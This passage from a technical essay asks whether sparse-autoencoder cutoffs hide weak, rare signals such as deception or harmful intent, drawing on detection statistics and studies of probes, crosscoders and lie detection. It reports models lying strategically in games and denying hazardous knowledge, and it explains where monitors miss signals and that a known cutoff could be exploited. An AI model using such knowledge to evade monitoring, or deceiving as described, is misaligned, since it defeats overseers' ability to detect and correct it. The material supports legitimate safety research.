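A dot product of only 0.1 between each pair of latents more than doubles the squared error, because there are 105 pairs and each one adds to it. All 15 activations are 0.2 in every row, so an analyst can't judge the error from their sizes alone.

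Balagansky and colleagues found that in ordinary TopK SAEs, the directions of the active latents became more similar towards the weaker end of the ranking, which is a reason to expect overlap in practice. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also describes how several latents can jointly represent one very large component of the vector while the other parts of their directions cancel out. If a cutoff deletes only some of these latents, the unwanted parts of the others remain in the reconstruction.

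The plateau experiments suggest a small discount for errors spread over many directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response as depending on the sum of each component raised to a power p. With p = 2, only the overall distance would count. They measured about 2.3 for concept directions. If their formula for two directions also holds for 15, the 15 perpendicular deletions would affect the model about as much as a single change of

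(15 × 0.2^2.3)^(1/2.3) ≈ 0.65

That is somewhat less than 0.77, but still more than three times the size of any single deleted activation.

### What an average hides

Riggs and Brinkmann's 0.08 increase in loss is an average over tokens. The cutoff might have raised the loss by 0.08 on every token, which would make each prediction slightly worse. Or it might have raised the loss by 5 on 1.6% of tokens and left the rest unchanged. The model would then have lost something important on particular texts, since a loss increase of 5 divides the probability of the correct token by about 148.

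A rarer signal leaves almost no trace in the average. Suppose a weak activation is worth 5 nats (the unit of these losses) on one token in 100,000 and nothing elsewhere. Deleting it raises the mean loss by

5 / 100,000 = 0.00005

That is 1,600 times smaller than 0.08. A test on 100,000 tokens would have a 37% chance of containing no affected token. Even in a much larger sample, ordinary variation could hide the effect. If the cutoff's effect on other tokens has a standard deviation of 0.3, an analyst needs about 144 million tokens to reduce the standard error to half of 0.00005.

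Real SAEs can also do much worse on a rare kind of token than on average. *Breaking the Block* (2025) measured KL divergence for JumpReLU SAEs on chat models, both overall and on special tokens, the markers that structure a conversation. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the divergence on special tokens was 3, 12 and 22 times the overall figure under three training methods. The SAE with the lowest divergence, both overall and on special tokens, had the largest ratio, so its overall figure understated its special-token divergence the most.

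### Measurements that would reveal the loss

Some common scores understate the damage. One compares the loss increase from the SAE with the increase from setting the entire activation vector to zero. Zeroing the vector ruins the model, so almost any SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues point out that the GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, even though it reduced the model to the level of one trained with a tenth of the compute. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a similar score for KL divergence. If removing the activations causes a divergence of 10, a cutoff that doubles the SAE's divergence from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

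A better test is to record the KL divergence and loss increase for every token and examine the worst cases. Even the 99.9th percentile is too low to isolate a signal that appears on one token in 100,000, because a hundred times as many tokens lie above that percentile. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 100 would carry the signal. Sorting the tokens by either measure should put many of these near the top, where a person can read them and look for a pattern.

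A targeted test needs far fewer texts if the analyst already suspects which signal is at risk. On texts chosen because they contain the signal, the average increase at the relevant token would be 5 instead of 0.00005, so a few dozen texts would be enough to detect it. A matching set without the signal shows whether the cutoff harms that kind of text in general.

The test should also separate the cutoff's effect from the SAE's other errors. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) describes a suitable method, though for strong latents. The method subtracts the contributions of selected latents from the model's original activation vector, keeps everything else, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, and measures a chosen behaviour. Subtracting the contributions of all activations below a cutoff at once would show their combined effect on an otherwise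 intact model. As a control, the analyst could move the vector the same distance in the realistic random directions that Lee and Heimersheim used. If deleting the weak activations does more harm than the control, their directions carry something the model uses.

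## Could a cutoff delete safety-relevant signals?

Signs of deception or of a harmful request may be weak, and they may be too rare to show up in a model's average loss. Whether a cutoff would hide them depends partly on the monitor's task. The denoising theorems concern estimating every value accurately, but a monitor may only need to detect whether any signal is present, which can be possible even without identifying the values that carry it.

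### Detecting a signal without locating it

Donoho and Jin analysed this easier problem in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2004). Their examples include the early stages of a bioweapon attack, when a few places report slightly more illness than usual, and messages hidden in a few frequencies.

Their rare-and-weak model has n independent measurements with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Either every measurement is pure noise, or a small share ε of them also carry a signal of strength μ. Two numbers, β and r, set how rare and how weak the signal is:

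ε = n^(−β)  
μ = √(2r ln n)

β lies between 1/2 and 1, so the carriers are too few to shift the overall average noticeably. r lies between 0 and 1, so each carrier is weaker than the universal threshold and the largest noise values can hide it.

Higher criticism is a test for this situation. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and proudly finds 11 of them significant at the 5% level. Noise alone would produce 12.5 on average, so 11 is a disappointing result. Donoho and Jin make the same comparison at many levels instead of one. They convert each measurement to a p-value, the chance that noise alone would be at least as large, and sort the p-values from smallest to largest. The test statistic is the largest value, over the smaller half of the p-values, of

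√n × (i/n − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

where pᵢ is the ith smallest p-value. The share of measurements that reach a given level is i/n, and the share that noise alone should produce is pᵢ. The formula expresses the difference between them in standard deviations.

In one of their simulations, 1,000 of a million measurements contain a signal of 2.04σ. The universal threshold, 5.3σ, keeps fewer than one of the 1,000 on average. Above 4.08σ, noise accounts for about 23 values and the measurements with a signal add about 21, which puts the total more than four standard deviations above the count expected from noise. Over 100 repetitions, higher criticism clearly separated data with signals from data without them, but it doesn't identify which of the roughly 43 values above 4.08σ contain a signal.

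4.08σ is twice the signal's strength. Donoho and Jin found that this is the most informative level to examine when r is below 1/4. Few carriers reach it, but as the level rises, noise becomes rarer even faster than carriers do.

They also calculated how strong a signal must be. The detection boundary is

ρ(β) = β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4  
ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for larger β

As n grows, the error rates of higher criticism approach zero if r is above the boundary, and every test becomes useless if r is below it. Identifying which latents carry the signal is much harder and requires r to exceed β. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, β = 0.6 means that about 49 carry the signal.

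| Task | r must exceed | Strength of each carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that carriers exist, using higher criticism | 0.10 | 1.4σ |
| Detect that carriers exist, using only the largest value | 0.14 | 1.6σ |
| Pick out the carriers | 0.60 | 3.4σ |

These figures apply in the limit of very large n. With only 16,384 latents, 49 carriers of 1.4σ add less than one standard deviation to any term of the statistic, and a convincing result requires more than three. Carriers of 2.5σ would be enough, because noise alone produces about 4 values above 3.5σ and the carriers add about 8, an excess of four standard deviations.

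A signal can sometimes still be detected after a cutoff. The universal threshold would keep at least one of the 49 carriers of 2.5σ about three-quarters of the time, and noise rarely passes it, so an analyst would often still detect the signal. The loss is greater when the carriers are weaker but more numerous, as in the simulation with a million measurements.

### Choosing latents for a classifier

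In their review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) discuss a related result about classifiers that combine many weak clues. They consider thousands of candidate measurements, a few of which help to separate two classes. The analyst scores each candidate on the training examples and keeps those that score above a cutoff. Choosing the cutoff means deciding what share of useless candidates to accept.

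Under the rare-and-weak model, the cutoff with the fewest classification errors keeps almost no useless latents when r exceeds β. When r is between β/3 and β, useless latents make up (β − r)/(2r) of those kept. Below β/3, nearly all the kept latents are useless. With 49 useful latents among 16,384, the useless share at this cutoff is 15% if useful latents score 3σ on average, 43% at 2.5σ and 96% at 2σ. A very low cutoff can be best because it also keeps most of the useful latents, each of which contributes a little toward the correct classification.

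Donoho and Jin illustrate this approach with data on 12,533 genes from patients with two kinds of lung cancer. Higher criticism set the cutoff at 2.65σ, compared with 4.3σ for the universal threshold. This kept 182 genes, and the resulting classifier labeled all 149 test samples correctly. Noise alone would put about 100 genes past the 2.65σ cutoff, so more than half of the 182 may have been useless.

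Statisticians disagree about how much better higher criticism is than other ways of choosing a cutoff. *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding* (Donoho and Jin, 2008) showed that cutoffs based on the false discovery rate succeed over a substantially smaller range of rare and weak signals than higher criticism does. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (Klaus and Strimmer, 2011) later found that wherever individual signals can be identified, higher criticism gives practically the same cutoff as a simple rule based on the estimated probability that a value is noise. The choice of method therefore matters mainly when the signals are too weak to identify.

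For SAEs, the cutoff in these results applies to how useful a latent is across the training texts, not to how strongly it activates on a token. The theory is a reason to keep latents that are only slightly useful. It supports keeping weak activations only if the latents are useful because of those activations.

### Adding up evidence across a text

A monitor can also combine weak readings of one latent over many tokens. Suppose deception raises a latent's pre-activation by 0.5σ on each of 400 tokens, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on one token, and the noise is independent across tokens. The sum of the readings rises by 200σ, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √400 × σ = 20σ, so the shift is 10 standard deviations.

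A cutoff of 4.4σ on each token almost always misses a signal of 0.5σ per token. A reading passes only if noise adds another 3.9σ, which happens about once in 21,000 tokens. Over 400 tokens, the chance that any reading passes is about 2%. Adding up the values after the cutoff doesn't help, because the cutoff has usually removed them all.

Tokens in real text aren't independent. Topic and style affect many tokens at once, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. The table shows how much the same shift would stand out under different assumptions.

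| Correlation of the noise between tokens | Shift in the sum, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 0.5 between neighbours, halving with each further token | 5.8 |
| 0.9 between neighbours, falling by a tenth with each further token | 2.3 |
| 0.01 between every pair | 4.5 |
| 0.1 between every pair | 1.6 |

If the correlation fades with distance, a longer text gives stronger evidence. But if every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the shift in the sum never exceeds about 1.6 standard deviations, however long the text is. At the same false-alarm rate as the 4.4σ cutoff, the sum would reveal the shift only about one time in ten.

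An analyst who knows the correlations can recover some of this loss, for example by comparing a text with honest texts on the same topic. Donoho and Jin write that higher criticism can likewise perform poorly when measurements are strongly correlated. A modified version first transforms the measurements using their known correlations, which can sometimes make detection easier than with independent noise.

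### The price of a lower cutoff

A monitor that raises an alarm on single readings needs a high cutoff. Over a million readings of pure noise, a cutoff of 3σ raises about 1,350 false alarms and a cutoff of 4.4σ about 5. If a person spends five minutes on each, reviewing them takes more than 110 hours at the lower cutoff and less than half an hour at the higher one. Reviewers who see more than a thousand false alarms for every real case may also stop taking the alarms seriously.

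Summing the readings in each text before applying a cutoff can reduce this problem. A million readings make up 2,500 texts of 400 tokens. If the noise is independent, an alarm set at 5 standard deviations of a text's sum would almost never go off by mistake, and it would catch nearly every text with the 0.5σ shift. These results are for one latent chosen in advance. A monitor that summed each of the 16,384 latents separately would raise about 12 false alarms over the same texts.

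Summing can also hide a brief signal. A 6σ reading on one token passes the 4.4σ cutoff, but it adds only 6σ to a sum whose noise has a standard deviation of 20σ. A monitor that has to catch both kinds of signal therefore needs both tests, and it has to compute each text's total from unthresholded values. Anyone who knows a monitor's cutoff may also be able to exploit it.

### Bioweapons prompts and the SAE remainder

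These calculations show that a cutoff could hide a safety-relevant signal, but not whether real signals are spread out in this way. Some of the first evidence on that question came from Anthropic in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained simple classifiers on either an SAE's latents or the raw activation vector to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biology. They used an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and presented the work as preliminary.

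Classifiers using the latents performed roughly as well as those using raw activations. Classifiers given each latent's maximum over the prompt did as well or slightly better on synthetic prompts, but slightly worse on a dataset labelled "human". On prompts translated into other languages or encodings, the latents had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

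Bricken and colleagues then trained a classifier on the SAE remainder alone, and it did about as well as the other two. They didn't investigate why, but they suggested that shrinkage from their L1 penalty leaves part of every active latent in the remainder.

Suppose the penalty subtracts 0.5 from every pre-activation and sets anything below 0.5 to zero. A latent with a pre-activation of 8 then has an activation of 7.5 and leaves 0.5 in the remainder, while a latent at 0.3 has an activation of zero and leaves the full 0.3. A classifier could use either leftover amount, since it can give a small value a large weight. It could also use concepts for which the dictionary has no latent. The result shows that the remainder contains useful information about harmful prompts, but not that weak latents supplied it. Repeating the test after correcting the shrinkage would rule out the first explanation,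 that the information came from strong latents.

The researchers also trained decision trees, which classify a prompt through a few yes-or-no questions about its latents. In their example, every cutoff was close to zero, so the tree mainly checked whether latents for topics such as dangerous pathogens were active at all. A higher cutoff could have changed its answers. But the trees performed worse than the other classifiers. The researchers suspected that using each latent's maximum over a prompt might encourage overfitting, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents.

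### Demonstrated losses

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured more directly what an SAE loses. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the probes on new datasets that included unfamiliar jailbreaks (text added to a prompt to get around a model's refusals).

A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. The researchers had expected probes restricted to a few SAE latents to generalise better, because such probes would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. But probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts and generalised worse than the probe on raw activations.

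They also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the whole vector. On familiar test prompts, these probes had an AUROC only 0.0018 lower than probes on the original vector, but on the unfamiliar prompts it was 0.048 lower. A drop of 0.048 from an AUROC of 0.999 would take a probe from misranking one pair of prompts in 1,000 to about one in 20. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed almost all of the loss.

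This result shows a loss of safety-relevant information, but the cutoff may not be the cause. The SAE deletes values below its thresholds, but it may also lack latents for some relevant concepts. When the researchers trained the SAE further on chat conversations, the loss on unfamiliar prompts fell from 0.048 to 0.039, so some of the original loss probably came from the SAE's training data.

The team concluded that current SAEs don't find the concepts this task needs and gave SAE research a lower priority. Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, replied that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better. Marks saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, not of whether SAEs decompose activations well. A member of the team answered that several other applications had also failed, and that a clear gap, unlike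 a small one, suggests that SAEs are missing the right concepts. Marks's objection works well against the sparse probes, but it doesn't explain the loss in the reconstruction, where the probe could use everything the SAE had kept.

A clearer case of deletion by a sparsity penalty comes from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, such as a base model and the same model further trained into a chat assistant. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of both models at once. Each latent has one activation but two learned directions, one for each model. If a latent's direction in the base model has zero length, analysts call the latent "chat-only" and may conclude that fine-tuning introduced the concept.

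Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that an L1 penalty can make a concept look new to the chat model when fine-tuning only strengthened it. In the simplest case, with λ = 0.25, the penalty reduces a latent's contribution to each model by 0.125, to a minimum of 0. A concept with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model therefore ends up with 0.875 and 0.

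To find such cases, the researchers checked whether a supposedly chat-only latent could help explain the base model's remainder. They found the scaling factor that best fitted the latent's contribution to the base model's remainder, then divided it by the corresponding factor for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is missing from the base model's remainder. In an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, the ratio reached about 0.5 for some of the 3,176 chat-only latents. Most of the 3,176 failed this test or a second one, which checked whether other latents already represented the concept in the base model.

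The L1 penalty caused the misleading result, not cutoffs in general. A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which also removes small activations, had ratios close to zero, and most of its chat-only latents were genuine. They included latents for harmful requests, false statements by the user and several reasons to refuse. A safety researcher who wants to know what fine-tuning added would therefore do better with BatchTopK.

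Even then, much of the difference between the models stayed outside the dictionary. Minder and colleagues transferred the parts of the chat model that the crosscoder had captured into the base model's activations, then measured how closely the resulting predictions matched the chat model's. This closed 59% of the gap over whole responses. Transferring only the remainder, which the crosscoder had not captured, closed slightly more. Over the first nine tokens, the captured parts closed 78% of the gap and the remainder closed much less. The remainder is therefore relevant to behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it consists of weak values that a cutoff removed.

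### Possible losses

The evidence on deception is harder to interpret. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which lying about their team helps them win. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma 2 model, the researchers then examined SAE latents whose automatic labels concerned deception. Most were inactive during the lies, including those labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Only one, for secrecy, was reliably active. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, changing more than 100 latents with similar labels didn't stop the model from lying.

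A cutoff could explain the inactive latents if their pre-activations rose during lies but stayed below the thresholds. Misleading labels are at least as likely an explanation. A latent that is active on stories about betrayal may represent deception as a topic, and may not be active when the model itself deceives someone. Comparing the latents' pre-activations on lies and on honest answers would help separate the two explanations. Higher pre-activations on lies would suggest that the cutoff hid a signal, while no difference would suggest that the labels are misleading.

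DeLeeuw and colleagues found a clearer pattern in a second setting, where a model could trade illegally on inside information. Across 149 prompts, the latents taken together separated responses that made the trade from refusals. This fits the idea that a signal can be detected across many latents even when it can't be found in any single labelled one. But the latents that differed most concerned quantities, market regulation and financial transactions, so they may have reflected the prompts' content instead of dishonesty. The researchers call their results preliminary.

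Some deception-related latents activate strongly. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared a model's latents under instructions to answer truthfully or deceptively. At each layer, the two latents that differed most were almost fully on under one instruction and off under the other. No reasonable cutoff would hide that difference. However, these latents may respond to the instruction to lie, which would be absent if a model deceived people on its own initiative.

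The best test so far of whether an SAE's thresholds remove signs of deception found little loss. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained seven kinds of probe on Gemma 2 27B, using either raw activations or the latents of a JumpReLU SAE. They tested the probes on four kinds of lie, including one in which the model denies having hazardous knowledge that it does have. The table shows the AUROC of two probes. The first is an ordinary linear probe trained on other lies. The second is trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, and it reads the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last answer was deceptive.

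| Type of lie | Trained on other lies: raw | Trained on other lies: latents | Trained on the same kind: raw | Trained on the same kind: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Keeping the user's gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

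With suitable training data, the latents were almost as informative as the raw activations, so most of the detectable signal survived the SAE's thresholds. Both kinds of probe did poorly without such data, and they did worse than guessing on the last type of lie. In this experiment, the choice of training examples mattered far more than the cutoff. Moustafa and colleagues studied the SAE at only one layer and didn't test whether the small differences were statistically significant. A probe trained on many examples of a lie may also make up for a deleted signal by using others that an analyst reading labels would overlook.

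Fine-tuning can leave traces that are easy to find by averaging. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. The models had been trained, for example, to give risky financial advice or believe false facts about baking. The researchers ran each pair of models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and, for each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference in activations across the texts. The average often revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent given this information identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and it did more than 30 times better on specific details.

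Averaging 10,000 independent texts reduces random variation by a factor of 100, so the method could detect a trace far too weak to see in any one text. A constant shift of only 0.05σ would stand out by 5 standard deviations, but a cutoff applied to each text before averaging would probably remove it. The researchers describe the traces they found as strong, though, so the experiment doesn't show that safety-relevant traces are weak. They suspect overfitting, because mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. A model trained on varied data might give an auditor much less to find.

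Audits would be the most direct test of whether cutoffs hide anything important, but the evidence from 2026 is limited. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) compared models' responses to 75 biology prompts with the activity of latents for hazards, refusal and similar categories, to find refusals in which hazard-related latents remained active. For Gemma 4 E2B, DeLeeuw trained a TopK SAE that keeps 32 latents per token, then averaged each latent over the response. A latent ranked 33rd on every token would average zero even if its pre-activation rose consistently, which is the same weakness as in the 400-token example.

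DeLeeuw's study gives no evidence that its cutoff deleted safety-relevant signals. On Gemma 4, its score for the mismatch between words and latents separated refusals from compliant answers with no overlap, so the 32 strongest latents contained enough information to tell them apart. False positives were a more visible problem. In a larger set of prompts, the audit flagged refusal-related latents as active on 82% of harmless biology prompts even though the model answered them. A lower cutoff could only have made these latents active more often. Both results are weak evidence, because DeLeeuw built the audit during a weekend hackathon and, on a separate set of Gemma 2 prompts, the score ranked harmless prompts as more suspicious than hazardous ones.

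### Reading raw activations instead

A monitor can use a linear probe instead of an SAE. The probe takes the original activation vector as input, including every small value, and needs little compute. Smith and colleagues' near-perfect probe for harmful intent is a strong argument for this approach. If developers already have a good probe for a behaviour, a cutoff in their SAE matters little for detecting that behaviour. They can use the SAE, with whatever cutoff makes it readable, to investigate the texts that the probe flags.

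The probe still needs examples of the behaviour, and the results on lies show that poor examples make a poor monitor. SAEs also helped Smith and colleagues clean their data before they trained the final probes. They used latents to discover that their harmless prompts included questions while their harmful ones were all instructions. They removed this and similar differences, which presumably helped the raw probe too.

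How much the cutoff matters for safety therefore depends on how often developers will lack suitable examples. Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from such cases. For instance, it may be hard to collect data that distinguishes a model that reports its own beliefs from one that reports its human supervisor's, because the two give the same answer whenever the supervisor is right. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would be a problem in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as they would otherwise put into interpretability. If Marks is right, auditors will sometimes have to search an SAE's latents without knowing what they are looking for, and they won't have a probe to catch what the cutoff removed.
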